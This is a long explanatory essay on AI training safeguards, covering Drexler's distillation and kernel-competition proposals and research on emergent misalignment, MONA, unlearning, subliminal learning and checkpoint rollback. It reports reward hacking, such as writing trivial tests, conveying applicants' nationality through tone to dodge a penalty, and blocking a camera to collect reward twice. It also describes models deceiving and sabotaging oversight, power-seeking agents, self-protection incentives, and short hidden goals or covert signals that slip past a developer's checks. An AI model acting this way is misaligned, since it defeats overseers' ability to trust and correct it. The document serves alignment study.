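With λ at 0.1, the change adds about 0.037 to J, so training will make it only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.037. In a summary of their work on narrow misalignment, Soligo and colleagues report using a KL penalty to train models that gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. But the misalignment spread to other questions after only a little more training without the penalty.

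Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this penalty with several other remedies:

- **Persona vector:** The developer adds a pattern of internal activity associated with evil behaviour during training and removes it afterwards. Since the pattern already supplies the bad behaviour, training has less reason to build it into the weights.
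- **Inoculation prompt:** The developer does the same thing with words, telling the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant, then leaves out the instruction in use.
- **Selected safe examples:** The developer mixes in about 5% of ordinary, harmless examples, choosing ones that deliberately misaligned models predict much less well than an aligned model does.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. A good remedy should reduce misalignment on general questions without preventing the model from learning what it's taught, even bad advice. The last column comes from a separate, harmless task in which the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols.

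| Remedy | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on medicine | Score on altered arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.2% | 29.7% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% | 34.6% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 36.1% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the new arithmetic, because it penalises every departure from the old behaviour, good or bad. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Persona vectors failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a model's score on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but the score didn't improve at all when training used a weak vector, and it fell to 38% with a strong one. Kaczér and colleagues consider the selected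 examples the best remedy overall. Most of these scores come from single training runs, so small differences between the remedies mean little.

Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting in 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues found that adding one instruction could limit the side effects of fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues used the method to reduce flattery and cheating on tests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small set of extra weights that already produce the unwanted behaviour. The developer keeps these weights fixed while training the model on its task.

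Repair after training may also be possible. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but this turned out to depend largely on differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. A developer who relies on a quick repair should check that further training does not undo it.

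A side-effect penalty penalizes changes in the world, which are harder to define than the changes in a model's outputs that a KL penalty measures. Drexler pointed to a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein for AI with reduced impact. Any such penalty needs a baseline. For example, a system that waters a field could drain a neighbour's pond to do it. If the penalty measures how far the pond moves from its starting level, the system will avoid draining it, but in a drought it may also pump water in to stop a natural fall. If the penalty instead compares the pond's level with what it would have been had the system done nothing, the developer needs a reliable prediction of the weather and everyone else's water use.

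The developer must also decide which effects matter, since every action changes something. Drexler proposed training a separate model to predict what people would consider relevant and would approve of. The developer would then not have to list every possible harm, but the penalty would depend on another learned score, which may be wrong.

### When the score stops measuring success

Most objectives are proxies for what the developer wants. For example, developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. At first, answers with higher predicted scores are usually better. Later, the chatbot begins to produce answers that score well because the reward model overrates them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the point at which increasing the proxy reward reduces the true reward.

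Gao and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one fixed reward model in place of human judges, so they could calculate the "true" reward exactly, and trained other systems against imperfect copies of its judgement. As the system moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula as

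R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls back to its starting level when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | Change in true reward |
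|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 |
| 7.4 | +1.36 (the peak) |
| 25 | +0.98 |
| 55 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −1.51 |

The proxy score can keep rising after true performance peaks, so the developer can't use it to tell when to stop. To stop training near the peak, the developer needs a separate measure, such as ratings from people whose judgements aren't used in training. If the developer tests hundreds of checkpoints and picks the one with the highest rating, that measure gradually becomes a proxy too. A KL penalty limits how far the model moves along the same curve by reducing the reward more the further the model gets from its starting point.

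Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. Models often exploit the length of their answers, but correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Reward hacking is the wider term for a system getting a high reward in a way its designer would not have wanted. Flattery is a common case, because people tend to rate answers that agree with them highly. Learning to cheat may also affect a model's other behaviour. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that hacked rewards on real coding tasks, but it did become more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight. Others have since reported broader effects, even from training on harmless forms of cheating. *Inoculation Adapters* cites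 a 2025 finding that inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90% in the kind of reinforcement learning companies use for real products. The likely reason is that when the instructions permit a shortcut, taking it no longer teaches the model to disobey.

Drexler takes the objective as given in his claim about strong optimisation. If the score is slightly wrong, stronger optimisation will fit the system more narrowly to the wrong target. Penalising resource use does not prevent this, because cheating is often the least resource-intensive way to get the score. For example, writing a program that recognises the test cases can take less computation than solving the problem.

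### Rewarding one step at a time

Some forms of cheating take several steps, with an early action that looks harmless and pays off later. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval to remove the incentive for this kind of cheating (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025, *MONA*).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action for its own reward and for all the later rewards it leads to:

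r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ, a number up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA sets γ to zero, so that later rewards have no influence on the current action. By itself, this would make it hard to teach long tasks. An overseer therefore adds an approval score for each action, based on how useful it seems likely to be. The system can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only one whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

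Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets a reward of 0.8 for writing valid tests, whether thorough or trivial, and then up to 1 for passing them. If thorough tests lead to a second reward of 0.6 and trivial tests lead to one of 1, the totals are 1.4 and 1.8, so ordinary training with γ at 1 favours trivial tests. With MONA, both kinds of test earn 0.8, so the model gains nothing by making the next step easy. If the overseer also gives a little credit for thoroughness, thorough tests earn more.

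Farquhar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model received the same feedback and got lower rewards in training, but it wrote better programs.

In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then approved or rejected them from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that using the applicant's nationality would always give the "right" decision, and penalised any summary that mentioned it. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher and a doubtful one for an English teacher with identical finances. When the researchers swapped nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's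 performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The third experiment used a simple simulated world in which the system was supposed to push one box into a hole. A system that planned far enough ahead learned to block a camera with a box and collect the reward twice, but the MONA system did not.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In one variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues set the approval score by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The summaries began to signal nationality again, because the fixed copy responded to their tone.

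MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect. It also gives up good strategies that people would not recognise in advance. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They do not recommend it for current systems, for which they would first improve monitoring.

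### What training selects for

Short horizons, prices and penalties all change what training favours. Drexler thought this mattered more than any resemblance between AI systems and living things. Evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced, so animals try to stay alive. AI developers keep the systems that do their tasks well and discard the rest. Development doesn't reward a system for wanting to continue existing, and if resources have a price, any effort the system spends on that counts against it. Drexler wrote that optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". In his view, people expect a capable system to have human-like goals partly because they carry over assumptions from biology.

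Systems that do short tasks have the least reason to protect themselves. A translation system that finishes in a second gains nothing from doing so. A system that works on a project for weeks may be more likely to finish if it avoids interruption, so an objective that rewards only the finished project could unintentionally favour self-protection. A developer can reduce this risk by dividing the work into short tasks with separate rewards, or by rewarding the system for stopping when told to.

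A deeper objection is that training selects behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims for high ratings may act identically as long as the ratings are accurate. Evolution favoured reproduction but produced people who want many other things and use contraception. Similarly, a trained system may pursue aims that were not part of its objective, and it is uncertain whether pressure to be compact makes this more or less likely.

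Emergent misalignment shows that what a model learns can differ greatly from its training objective. GPT-4o, for example, recommended bank robbery although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes the incentive to cheat over several steps, but that a model with a settled "character" might cheat anyway. Kaczér and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2023), who trained agents purely for reward in text-based games. The agents began to seek power and behave unethically early in training, and did so more as it went on. The games may have rewarded power directly, so the results illustrate a badly chosen objective better than a hidden aim.

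A developer can test for the difference by changing the situation so that the intended aim and the suspected one would lead to different actions, as Farquhar and colleagues did when they swapped the applicants' nationalities. This works only for aims that someone has thought of. The objective also has less influence on a model's final aims when training starts from a general language model, which can already play many characters. Drexler's argument about selection applies more clearly to a specialist trained from scratch on its own task.

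## Distilling a compact learner

A developer who wants to train a specialist from scratch first needs a system that can learn. Drexler planned for a situation in which the best learners are large, opaque and full of knowledge that nobody has recorded. He proposed MDL distillation, which uses such a learner to build a much smaller one that keeps the ability to learn and almost nothing else.

MDL distillation differs from teacher-student distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. If the teacher gives a photograph a probability of 0.70 of showing a dog, 0.29 a wolf and 0.01 a teapot, the student trains on all three numbers, which carry more information than the label "dog". The developer normally decides the student's size in advance and wants the student to keep as much of the teacher's competence as possible. MDL distillation would discard most of the old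 system's competence, and the new system need not imitate the old one.

Nobody has yet reported doing MDL distillation as Drexler described it. Teacher-student distillation is routine, and experiments on it give the best available evidence about what a new system inherits from an old one.

### The Improve operator

Drexler assumed that some AI systems can already build better AI systems, and he wrote this ability as an operator called Improve. It takes a system that does the work, a system to work on, and a metric that defines improvement. He gave three versions:

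1. Improve(base AI, object AI, smarter) produces a system that performs better on a set of tasks.
2. Improve(base AI, object AI, smaller) produces a smaller system that still performs the tasks adequately.
3. Improve(initial AI, initial AI, minimum description length) produces the most compact general learner that the initial AI can construct with the resources it has.

The tasks matter as much as the metric, because without them the shortest system is an empty file. Drexler proposed testing candidates after they had learned from a suitable curriculum. If they had to translate Chinese immediately, every candidate would need to have Chinese built in. With a curriculum to supply the words, a built-in vocabulary of 50,000 words at 40 bits each would add 2 million bits to a candidate's description without improving its result. Candidates would still need the ability to learn a language, because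 no curriculum can teach a system that cannot learn. The tests also have to be broad, and they have to include improving other AI systems if the product is to keep that ability.

Writing a compact general learner is a programming task, much like writing a compact program that can learn chess, and an AI system can do it without modifying itself. So Drexler thought it misleading to ask why a system would work towards a smaller system when it could work towards a more intelligent one.

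The distilled learner is of little use until people teach it something, so the procedure continues:

1. Developers expand the learner by giving it more computation and a recorded course of general material that helps it learn how to learn.
2. They copy the expanded learner and teach each copy one subject, again recording what they teach.
3. They can then distil each specialist a second time, testing only its performance in its own subject. The ability to learn no longer helps it pass, so the shorter version can drop it. The result is a specialist with fixed content.

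The length of a description is hard to define. Theorists usually use the length of a program for a Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer. Drexler rejected this as impractical and suggested a high-level programming language with a library of ready-made algorithms, which the description could call by number. In a library of 65,536 routines, each call takes 16 bits. Real software also relies on libraries. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote a program of about 600 lines called nanoGPT that can train the smallest version of GPT-2, but that line count excludes the far larger library it uses.

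The contents of the library therefore don't count toward the length of the description. If one of the 65,536 entries is a Chinese dictionary, a description can give the learner the whole vocabulary with a 16-bit reference. The developer has to choose the library and check its contents, particularly if the system writing the description is not trustworthy. There is also no way to prove in general that a description is the shortest possible, so in practice the developer uses the shortest one found.

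### A competition between builders

In 2019 Drexler returned to the idea for a harder case, in which developers can build powerful AI systems but have good reason not to trust them. He proposed that the developers go back to an early, harmless version, redevelop it along several different paths, and have the resulting systems compete. Each system would submit a learning kernel, a compact system that can be expanded, with computation and some auxiliary components, into systems that perform a set of demonstration tasks. His example tasks included translation, vision, robot control, chemical synthesis, theorem proving and software development.

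The score is a weighted sum of two costs,

S = B + μR,

where B is the length of the kernel in bits, R is the computation and other resources needed to expand it, and μ is the price of those resources. The lowest score wins. Drexler measured B as the length of a string that a computer can decompress and compile to build the system. He wanted B to dominate, with μ just large enough to rule out kernels that take an unreasonable amount of computation to expand.

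The price of computation can decide which kernel wins, as in this invented example:

| Kernel | Length | Computation to expand | Score with μ = 100 | Score with μ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 million bits | 100 units | 8.01 million | 8.10 million |
| B | 7.9 million bits | 300 units | 7.93 million | 8.20 million |

The shorter kernel scores better under the lower penalty on computation, but the higher penalty favors the faster kernel, even though it is 100,000 bits longer and some of those extra bits might hold unwanted content.

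No single builder decides what stays in the kernel, because the builders compete and a kernel with unnecessary content should lose to a leaner one. Drexler expected this competition to remove virtually all knowledge of the world, including geography, history, vocabulary and biology, and with it "any plausible basis for problematic plans". He thought this would hold even if the builders were unsafe to use for real-world tasks. However, his list of demonstration tasks includes strategic planning, so the kernel would have to be able to learn to make strategic plans even though it would contain none.

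### What fits in a megabyte

Suppose the winning kernel is 1 MB long, and the developer wants to know whether it could contain a reference work that takes up 10 MB even when compressed as far as possible, or a goal that takes 1,000 bits to state.

- size of the kernel: 1 MB = 8 million bits
- size of the reference work: 10 MB = 80 million bits, or ten times the kernel
- size of the goal: 1,000 bits = 125 bytes, or 0.0125% of the kernel

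The kernel could hold at most a tenth of the reference work, and then it would have no room for a learning algorithm. This is true no matter who wrote the kernel or how cleverly they encoded it, provided the library contains no copy of the work. But a 1 MB limit does nothing to exclude 125 bytes, which is about the length of one sentence of plain text.

Competition could still remove the goal if the goal didn't help the kernel pass its tests, and a perfect search would remove even one useless bit. But kernels from a real search differ in length for many reasons. If the differences are around 1%, or 80,000 bits, they are 80 times the size of the goal, so a kernel with an unwanted goal would win if its learning algorithm were slightly more compact.

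The table extends the example to content of intermediate size. The figures for the vocabulary and the plan are only illustrative.

| Content | Bits | Share of a 1 MB kernel | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference work | 80 million | 1,000% | The size limit |
| Vocabulary of 50,000 words | 2 million | 25% | Competition, if tests come after lessons |
| Detailed plan involving real places and people | 100,000 | 1.25% | Competition, if the leading kernels are close in length |
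| Short goal | 1,000 | 0.0125% | Nothing reliable |

Drexler argued that distillation would tend to remove plans, because a specific plan about the outside world must contain a lot of contingent information. He was probably right about plans. A plan to take over a particular company's computers needs addresses, software versions and employees' names, none of which helps a system learn.

A goal can be far shorter than a plan to achieve it. A kernel has to manage memory, processors and copies of programs as it expands, so it may already represent everything needed to express the goal of acquiring more computing power. A goal can also refer to things the system has yet to learn. The system can then learn about them from the curriculum and, once expanded, work out a plan that would have been too long to fit in the kernel.

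Drexler considered a related objection, that a hostile builder might hide a plan in structures the task requires so that nobody could find and remove it. He replied that another round of distillation could replace those structures with new, compact ones that do the same job, without anyone having to understand the originals. This is a good reply when the disguise adds a lot of complexity, but a weaker one when it adds only 1,000 bits, because the original structure is then barely more complex than its replacement.

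### Search and simple aims

A more worrying possibility is that compression favours systems that pursue goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) studied the case in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser. Such a system searches through possible actions for one that does well by an internal objective, which may differ from the objective its developers trained it on. They argued that pressure towards simple solutions makes training more likely to produce an optimiser, because a general search procedure can replace a long list of rules for particular situations.

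In chess, for example, a short program could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end and choosing a move that leads to the best result, whereas a table of the best move in every position would need more than 10⁴⁰ entries. The shortest perfect player is therefore a search procedure with a goal. MDL distillation requires more compression and a much wider range of tasks than ordinary training, so it should favour search even more strongly.

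Compression may also affect which goal the system ends up with. "Do what the user wants, within this task and without harmful side effects" depends on many ideas that are difficult to specify, whereas "make this number larger" needs very few. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in tests, the simpler one scores better on a metric based on length. Hubinger and colleagues compared this to evolution, which made animals avoid pain rather than care directly about how many descendants they have. Pain is much easier to specify in terms of what an animal can sense.

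One reply is that search is not dangerous in itself. The chess program searches an enormous number of positions but has no goals beyond the board. Drexler's argument applies here too, because each demonstration task has limits on time and resources, and a kernel with no knowledge of the world has little from which to form a wider goal. This is reassuring about the kernel, but less so about the systems people later expand from it, because those systems do learn about the world.

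Another reply is to penalise computation. Exhaustive search is short to describe but extremely slow, so a heavy penalty would favour systems that compute less. But in the earlier example, the same heavy penalty let the winning kernel contain 100,000 more bits. Raising the penalty μ discourages search but leaves more room for stored content, and lowering it does the reverse.

A goal that does not improve test results uses bits for no benefit, but some general goals probably do improve them. A drive to gather information could help a system learn almost anything, and it might carry over to settings where nobody wants the system to gather it. These objections show that a distilled learner's small size is no evidence against its having dangerous goals, though they do not show that it would have them.

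### Small models that reason

The nearest thing to a distilled learner in current practice is what Karpathy called a "cognitive core" in 2025, a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability. It would run all the time on a personal computer and look up facts it lacked. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel later that year, he suggested that a good core might need only about a billion parameters, because so much of a current model's capacity goes into memorising web pages.

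Karpathy mostly wanted better and cheaper models. Drexler had expected such motives to help, because separating knowledge from learning ability makes research easier to reproduce and often helps systems generalise. But a cognitive core would be much larger than the kernel in the worked example, and large enough to hold many copies of the reference work.

Some small models already reason much better than their limited knowledge would suggest. In November 2025, the Chinese social media company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 80.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition, slightly more than the original DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% and has 671 billion parameters. On graduate-level science questions, which require more stored facts, it scored 46.7% to DeepSeek-R1's 71.5%. But Weibo built it from an existing model trained on a huge amount of mathematical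 text. It has less knowledge mainly because it is small, and nobody recorded what that knowledge includes.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a network from Samsung's Montreal laboratory that is closer to an empty learner. It has 7 million parameters and no language ability, and it repeatedly revises its answer to a puzzle. After training on examples of visual puzzles, it solved about 45% of a public set called ARC-AGI-1. This shows that reasoning can need little stored knowledge, but the network is not a general learner, because it has to be trained separately for each family of puzzles, such as mazes or sudoku.

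None of these projects tested whether a small model could learn new subjects as well as a large one, the ability Drexler most wanted to preserve. Small models also tend to get their skills from larger ones, through teacher-student distillation or by training on text that larger models generated.

### What a student leaves behind

Distillation can remove an ability if the teacher model doesn't display it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They wanted to see if they could make the bilingual model as bad at Korean as the English-only one.

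They first trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two gave almost identical answers. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, on the same outputs. Then they tried to teach Korean to all three models. The bilingual model recovered it quickly, although its behaviour had shown no sign of it. The new network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern with arithmetic when they kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division.

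A developer usually won't have a model that completely lacks the unwanted ability to imitate, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearning methods, which suppress an ability without removing it from the weights. They then trained a randomly initialised student on the outputs of the suppressed model, the teacher. Retraining restored the ability much less easily in the students than in their teachers, and some students were nearly as resistant as models trained on perfectly filtered data. Distillation was less effective when unlearning had produced a worse teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, it worked less well with a method that left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones than with a method that left 80% and 1.3%.

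Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They replaced its weights, θ, with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the original to erase. With α at 0 the network is unchanged, and with both α and β at 1 it is completely random. Greater damage took more training to repair but made the unwanted ability harder to recover. At the strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation, not counting the original model's training. Only 0.01% of the training data needed labels, because the developer uses labelled examples just for the unlearning step.

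The results were less impressive when Lee and colleagues applied the method to a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, using the public tests of knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The method made the knowledge harder to recover in every case but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had similar trade-offs. The researchers thought the results were weaker because they had repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train it.

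This supports Drexler's view that a product need not inherit everything its producer contains. A new network with random weights can learn about the old one only through the old one's outputs, so it can't learn Korean from them if they contain none. It may still learn other things, depending on what else the outputs contain.

### Traits in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that outputs can transmit a teacher's preferences even when they seem to have nothing to do with them. Their main experiment went as follows:

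1. They instructed a language model to love owls, which made it the teacher.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists. The student started from the same base model but never saw the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the share of answers naming owls rose from 12% to over 60%. When earlier training had made the teacher broadly misaligned, its student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

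A network with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose its task output is a, and it has another output, a + b, that is irrelevant to the task. The teacher's weights both start at 0, and training on the task raises a to 1, so its irrelevant output also becomes 1. A student that starts at the same point and trains only to match the irrelevant output moves both weights equally, to 0.5. Its task output has risen half as much as the teacher's, although it was never trained on the task. If the student instead starts with a at 0 and b at 2, its irrelevant output starts at 2 and training has to lower it by 1, so a falls to −0.5, which is further from the teacher's task output than where it started.

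Cloud and colleagues demonstrated something similar with networks that recognise handwritten digits. The student trained only on a few spare outputs of the teacher, with random noise as input, and still recognised more than half of the digits. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain the result mathematically. If teacher and student start from the same weights and each takes one small step, the student's task outputs change by approximately

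Δz = −ηη′MMᵀg,

where η and η′ are the sizes of the steps, g is the direction that would make the task loss worse, and M measures how strongly the task outputs and spare outputs depend on the same weights. Multiplying g by this change gives −ηη′|Mᵀg|², which can't be positive, so to a first approximation matching the spare outputs never makes the student worse at the task. The guarantee depends on the shared start. Real training takes many steps, which weakens it, although Li and colleagues argue that part of the effect survives.

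### How training affects the transfer

Early attempts to repeat the number experiment gave inconsistent results. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The rank sets how many independent directions the addition can change the weights in. They found the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none when they trained all the weights.

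Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with a rank of 1 named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student in which all the weights could change. With 500,000 lists, a student in which all the weights could change also acquired the preference strongly. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise found that transfer needs neither LoRA nor a particular optimiser, and reported transmitting specific phrases of several words.

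Penalising the size of the change had the same effect as a low rank. At 10,000 lists, students with high ranks barely learned to prefer cats, but adding a penalty removed most of the difference between them and students with low ranks. This is awkward for developers, because a penalty that holds a model near its starting point was one of the better remedies for emergent misalignment. The result also bears on the objection about simple aims. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change, and that anything favouring simple solutions will favour it over memorising thousands of lists. This is still a hypothesis, and a preference for cats is far from a dangerous goal, but the size calculation for the 1 MB kernel doesn't rule out content this short.

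### Traits in correct answers

A developer could try to block hidden signals by choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's. This seems to work fairly well for lists of numbers, where only weak transfer has appeared, but it works much less well for ordinary text.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model on 22 short scenarios. One version became more willing to accept harm to people to meet its objectives, and the other became less willing. Both then served as teachers, answering science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. The researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained student models built from other base models on the answers.

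The students got better at answering the questions and shifted towards their teacher's attitude. In a test that required choosing between an operational goal and avoiding harm, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and it did not appear consistently in tests of whether students refused harmful requests.

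Tang and Yen looked for the signal in divergence tokens, the places where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding them from training cut the gap between the two Qwen students from 27.7 points to 19.6, and between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. Subsequent supervised fine-tuning for safety made the students avoid harm less often. Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, made them avoid it more often. Even so, students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified one.

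In a different experiment, *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) excluded the first divergent token in each example. The measured trait still grew from 1.1 to 7.1 as the number of examples rose from 10,000 to 60,000. More data from the same teacher can therefore strengthen an unwanted trait even after some cleaning.

These findings are compatible with the student's failure to learn Korean. The teacher's Korean was suppressed and it did not use the language, so the student had nothing to learn it from. A general disposition, however, can influence small choices in every answer, including correct answers about chemistry. Distillation is therefore better at removing an unused ability than at removing a general disposition.

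### Accepting work from an untrusted builder

None of the teachers in these experiments was trying to influence its student. Drexler wanted developers to avoid adversarial situations by returning to a harmless starting point, but traits can pass from one system to another without any adversary. An untrusted builder that writes a kernel directly has even more freedom, because it chooses every bit. The developer can control the library, count the full length, and compare kernels from builders with separate origins. The developer has good reason to reject a kernel that is 100,000 bits longer than its rivals, but can learn very little from a difference of 1,000 bits.

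The developer can start the student from random weights and limit what the teacher can vary. Suppose the teacher writes 10,000 explanations of 500 tokens each, and 2% of the tokens could easily have been different. The teacher then has 100,000 places to leave a signal, and even one bit in each would total 100 times the 1,000-bit goal. If the teacher may give only a final number in a fixed format, and a separate program checks that the number is right, the teacher has no choice about what to write. It could still signal by getting some questions wrong, so the developer should also keep only questions that several unrelated teachers answer correctly. The drawback is that the student never sees any reasoning, which is often why developers use a strong teacher.

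Limiting the teacher to scoring the student's own answers does not stop the teacher's caution from affecting the student. When Tang and Yen had the students write their own answers and used the teachers only to score them, Granite, one of the students, avoided harm 42.5% of the time with the cautious teacher and 33.4% with the other teacher.

The developer also needs to test the product after expanding and teaching it, because a short goal may have no visible effect until the system has learned enough to act on it. The tests should vary the instructions and include everyday requests as well as direct questions. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standard instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. Under that instruction, 97.9% of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. When the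 instruction identified it as Qwen instead, only 0.9% did.

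## Freezing the system and restoring earlier states

Some faults appear only after a developer deploys a system. They are much easier to repair if the developer saved checkpoints during training. Drexler described two uses for checkpoints. During development, a team that finds a problem can return to a checkpoint it judges unproblematic and repeat the work with different data, tasks or objectives. In use, a system can start every task from the same checkpoint, so nothing it learned in one task carries over into the next.

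### Saving a training run

Developers already save checkpoints, mainly because chips fail during long training runs and nobody wants to start again from the beginning. Resuming a run properly takes more than the weights. The team also needs to save:

- the optimiser state, which includes running averages of recent gradients that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each weight
- the position in the training data, the order of the remaining examples, and the state of any random number generators
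- the code, software libraries and settings
- the reward models and other graders in use, along with the test results so far

Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. If these and the weight itself take 4 bytes each, a checkpoint of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 1.2 terabytes, and 100 of them take up 120 terabytes. Storing them costs little compared with training the model.

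A fault may go unnoticed at first, so a team that wants to be able to restore the model to an earlier, unaffected state has to keep old checkpoints, perhaps for as long as the model and its successors are in use. It can overwrite them if it only wants protection against hardware failures. A sensible schedule is to save at regular intervals and just before each change of data, objective or tools, since these changes are the most likely cause of a new fault.

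When a fault appears, the team can then work as follows:

1. Write a test for the fault and run it on the saved checkpoints.
2. Find the latest checkpoint that passes, and go back further if the suspected cause entered the training earlier.
3. Test that checkpoint much harder, with hostile prompts or a little extra training, to see whether the fault is already there in a hidden form.
4. Change the data, tasks or objective and resume training. Drexler suggested adding rounds of distillation at this stage.
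5. Resume a second copy without the change. If the fault returns only in this copy, the change probably prevented it.
6. Keep testing both copies well past the point where the fault first appeared.

If a fault persists once it appears, the team can find where it began by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half of the range that can't contain that point, and repeating. Searching 1,000 checkpoints this way takes about ten tests. A fault that comes and goes takes many more. The team doesn't usually need to reproduce the old run exactly. Exact reproduction is much harder, and it matters more to inspectors who want to verify how a developer trained a model.

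### Finding when a fault began

The hardest step is choosing the checkpoint. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied when emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones, appears during fine-tuning. They trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, copies of the same models on secure code. They did this twice for each model, with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices made in training). They measured how well each checkpoint had learned to write insecure code and how it completed 240 unrelated sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal.

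Only two of the models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more with one. For these seven runs, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly worse than its copy trained on secure code. The table gives the training step of that checkpoint, out of 40, and in brackets the share of the coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Last safe step, first seed | Last safe step, second seed |
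|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Base | No significant misalignment | 32 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No significant misalignment | 28 (87.2%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 (96.6%) | 12 (75.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No significant misalignment | 36 (98.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 (93.3%) | 8 (100%) |

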